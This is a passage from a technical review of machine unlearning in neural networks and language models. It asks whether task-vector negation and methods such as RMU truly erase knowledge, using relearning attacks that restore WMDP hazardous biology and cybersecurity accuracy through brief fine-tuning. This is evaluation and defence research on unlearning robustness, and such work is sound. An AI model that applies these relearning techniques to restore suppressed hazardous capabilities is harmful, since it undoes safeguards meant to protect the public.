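Subtraction can produce this kind of recovery even in the two-weight model from the mathematical analysis. Half-strength negation moves the full model from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), where its answer to the forget example is 1, the same as the reference model's. Training the edited model on the retain example alone then raises the first weight to 1 but can't change the second, because that example's input is (1, 0). The model ends at (1, 0.5), and its forget answer rises to 1.5, halfway back to the full model's 2. The same training leaves the reference model's forget answer at 1, because that model already fits the retain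 example.

Here are the same calculations for three edits:

| Edit | Weights after the edit | Forget answer | Weights after retain training | Forget answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, λ = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Negation, λ = 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| PerTA-grad | (1/3, 0) | 1/3 | (1, 0) | 1 |

Immediately after the edit, half-strength negation is perfect on the forget answer and full negation is the worst of the three methods. After training on the retain example, full negation and PerTA both produce the reference model exactly, but the training brings back half of what half-strength negation removed.

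The half-strength edit got the right answer on the forget example partly by lowering a weight that the retain example also depends on. Repairing that weight raises the answer on the forget example again. The same could happen in Kim and colleagues' test of plain negation on CIFAR-10, where the edited network matched the reference's forget accuracy only because it got worse at the whole task.

### Distance from the original weights

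Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for properties of the weights that predict resistance to relearning. The more useful one was the Euclidean distance between the original network's weights and the unlearned network's. Methods whose forgotten knowledge came back almost completely had generally moved the weights only a short way. The most resistant methods moved them much further, either by adding random noise to every weight and then training on the retain set, or by rewarding distance while training on the retain set.

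Their second measure was linear connectivity, which they tested by measuring accuracy at points along a straight line from the original weights to the unlearned weights. If accuracy drops sharply in the middle and recovers at the far end, a barrier separates the two networks. They found a barrier between the original and the retrained network, and for some of the more resistant methods, but none for SCRUB. Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to relearning better than barriers did. One method built specifically to create a barrier stayed fairly close to the original weights and resisted relearning less well than the two that moved furthest.

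Resistance had a cost, since the methods that held out best also had the lowest test accuracy.

The direction of the movement matters as well as the distance. In the two-weight model, the reference at (1, 0) is one unit from the full model at (1, 1). An edit to (0, 1) would be equally far away, and its forget answer would also be 1. But training on the retain example would raise the first weight from 0 to 1 and restore the full model.

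Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, doubt that distance in weight space can protect large pre-trained models. Such a model's weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks, so an edit that keeps the model useful has little room to move the weights away from those solutions.

### Relearning in language models

Language models show the same fragility. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% from Deeb and Roger's original study. Xiao, Xu and colleagues used the same design with Llama-3.1-8B, putting 80% of the forget set in T and 20% in V. They used WMDP questions and questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

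The table compares RMU with the combination of techniques that resisted relearning best on the WMDP questions. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that came back.

| Questions and method | Original | Unlearned | Relearned | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity** | | | | |
| RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Combined method | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| **Biology** | | | | |
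| RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Combined method | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |
| **Dates of events** | | | | |
| RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| Combined method | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% |

The results don't include a model that never knew the facts, but the combined method gives a rough substitute. Its score on the biology questions rose by only 3.6 points, so training on T probably teaches little about V, and most of RMU's 23-point gain must have come from knowledge that was still in the weights. This reasoning would fail if the combined method had also made the model slower to learn anything new. It did leave general ability almost intact, with MMLU scores between 63.8% and 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model. Resistance therefore doesn't seem to require the loss of test accuracy seen in image classifiers.

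#### Why relearning works so quickly

Xiao and colleagues trace the fragility to the directions in which unlearning changes a model's activations. Activations vary a lot from text to text along a few directions that many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Gradient ascent made most of its changes along the high-variance directions, where relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the other directions.

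Their mathematical analysis, which treats the network as approximately linear, gives the share of the change that t steps of relearning will reverse along direction k:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²t)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction, and c is a constant. If cσ_k²t equals 3 for one direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change along it. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3%. The combined method therefore leaves the high-variance directions out of the unlearning loss, which pushes the edit into directions that relearning restores slowly.

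#### Good scores before the test, large recoveries after it

Ataee and Triantafillou (*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, 2026) gave every unlearned model the same brief training on 50 documents from the WMDP forget corpus, then repeated the multiple-choice questions. These are the biology results for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 69.8% before unlearning. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and DPO trains the model to prefer a substitute answer. The general questions come from MMLU, where the original model scored 65.7%.

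| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | General, unlearned | General, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |

The researchers point out that the methods that looked best before the test showed the largest recoveries. But a model that has forgotten little has little to recover, so the size of the recovery partly reflects how much the model had forgotten. The scores after relearning are more informative. The first four models all ended within about a point of the original 69.8%, whatever they had scored after unlearning. Adaptive-RMU had the lowest score of those four after unlearning but had no lasting advantage over DPO.

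After gradient ascent, extra training restored none of this model's forgotten knowledge, but only because the model had collapsed. Its accuracy on general questions was about the same as guessing both before and after the extra training. A tester who looked only at the biology questions would have counted this as excellent resistance to relearning.

A collapsed model can also recover with further training, and this can be mistaken for the return of forgotten knowledge. After gradient ascent, further training restored 16.5 points of Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous questions, about 55% of what it had lost. The same training raised its accuracy on general questions from 26.3% to 54.5%, recovering about 83% of that loss. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that the training partly repaired the whole model rather than specifically restoring the forgotten knowledge. This matters for negation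 too, because long chains of subtractions and badly scaled vectors can also destroy a model.

TRIAGE is mainly meant to show what unlearning did to a model without retraining it. Its main measure compares how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight before and after the edit. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those with a larger change in sensitivity on the forget text tended to recover more of the forgotten knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.65). Much of that correlation comes from three versions that had barely changed and so had nothing to recover. Among the five that had changed without collapsing, DPO had the largest change in sensitivity and the smallest recovery. The measure can show that an edit changed the model, but it can't replace a relearning test.

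#### A model that never learned the material

The TRIAGE results don't include a model that never knew the hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues tested something close to one, a Deep Ignorance model whose developers filtered hazardous biology out of its pre-training data. They counted how many training steps each model needed to reach 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The table shows results at the highest learning rate they tested. ELM is another unlearning method, and TAR tries to make a model resistant to relearning by simulating relearning during unlearning.

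| Model | Score before relearning | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, not unlearned | 48.2% | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |
| Filtered pre-training data | 40.8% | 126 |

The filtered model started with a much higher score than any of the unlearned models but took roughly two to six times as long to reach 60%. This is strong evidence that the unlearned models still held something useful. The gap was wider at a lower learning rate. The filtered model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while all the unlearned models reached 60% within about 70.

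The filtered model has a different base model from the others, so part of the gap may come from how quickly each base model learns. The 60% target is also higher than the original Llama model's score, so the test measures new learning as well as recovery. On this measure, unlearning made the knowledge harder to reach, since even ELM needed twice as many steps as the original model, but reaching it was still much easier than learning it for the first time.

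The conclusion also depends on how strong the test is. In the weakest training run, TAR's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7%, and an evaluator who stopped there would have declared it secure. In every stronger run, the score passed 60%. Ataee and Triantafillou used one setting for all their tests, so the small recoveries in their results are less informative than the large ones.

### Whether these results carry over to negation

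The simplest reason to think that negation only suppresses knowledge is that anyone who holds the vector can add it back. But this doesn't separate negation from retraining. Anyone who had stored the difference between the full model and the retrained reference could add it to the reference and get the full model back too:

θ_retrained + (θ_full − θ_retrained) = θ_full

In both cases the stored difference supplies the missing information, so the recovery is not evidence of what the edited weights contain. A developer who wants to honour an erasure request must therefore also delete the task vector, the fine-tuned copy and the full model. Someone without those files would have to recover the knowledge through further training, and the relearning studies suggest that other unlearning methods can be reversed with little training.

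There are good reasons to expect negation to behave like them. The distance between the full and edited models is λ‖τ‖, the scaling coefficient multiplied by the vector's length. The 95% rule limits λ, and ordinary fine-tuning limits the vector's length because it tends to converge. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* presents this convergence as an advantage of the method, but it may also make recovery easier, because it keeps the edited model close to the one that still has the knowledge.

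Negation also does badly on linear connectivity, which places it among the vulnerable methods by the standards of the image-classifier study. Each point on the straight line from the full model to the edited one is a weaker negation, so a search over λ shows whether there is a barrier. In the TOFU results from Cai and colleagues, retain extraction and utility both fell from the full model to half-strength negation and fell again at full strength, without the dip in the middle that would indicate a barrier.

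The analysis of high-variance directions also suggests that forgetting by negation is fragile. For a single training step, negation and gradient ascent are the same edit, so the theory of Xiao and colleagues applies to both. Over longer runs, each layer's part of the task vector is still approximately a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, which often lies mainly along directions that many inputs share. Variants that remove shared directions before subtracting, as *Unmerge* does, might resist relearning better, but none of these studies tested this.

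#### The case for clean-checkpoint vectors

All of these arguments work only if staying close to the full model is a bad sign. That is true for Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, because the retrained network started from random weights and ended far from the original. On TOFU, the full model and the retrained reference start from the same pre-trained model and share at least 90% of their fine-tuning data. The reference may therefore also be close to the full model, with no barrier between them, even though it was never trained on the forget set.

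Ataee and Triantafillou found that most unlearning runs on TOFU and on the news articles in MUSE hardly changed their sensitivity measure. They explain that removing something a model learned in a short fine-tuning run may need only a small change, so a small change could mean either a correct deletion or a failed one. WMDP is different because models learn hazardous biology throughout pre-training. The large recoveries on WMDP may therefore overstate how easily a model would regain facts about a few invented authors.

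A vector computed from a clean checkpoint could in principle bring the edited model close to the retrained reference. When all the training consists of one step from that checkpoint, the two models are identical, so the excess recovery is zero by definition. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments with planted false facts, a clean-checkpoint vector restored nearly all the accuracy lost to those facts, which is consistent with something similar happening in real models. If an edited model does end up near the reference, quick relearning isn't a fault, because the reference would relearn just as quickly.

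After plain negation with a clean-checkpoint vector, the model lost most of its retain extraction on TOFU, so it was not equivalent to the reference. This damage matters for recovery, as the two-weight model illustrates. If subtraction lowered the forget score partly by damaging weights that the retained authors also need, further training on those authors could bring the forgotten ones back. Full-strength subtraction avoided this in the two-weight model because it removed the whole second weight, but real networks don't divide so neatly.

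An experiment on TOFU could settle much of this quickly, since training a copy of the 1B model took less than five minutes even for the largest forget set. It would compare the full model, the retrained reference and two negated models, one using a vector from the full model and the other a vector from the original pre-trained model. The tester would set λ for each negated model so that its forget score matches the reference's and neither starts with an advantage. The tester would then train all the models on half of the forgotten authors and test them on the other half. A separate run that trains only on the retained authors would show whether repairing the damage is enough to bring the forgotten answers back.
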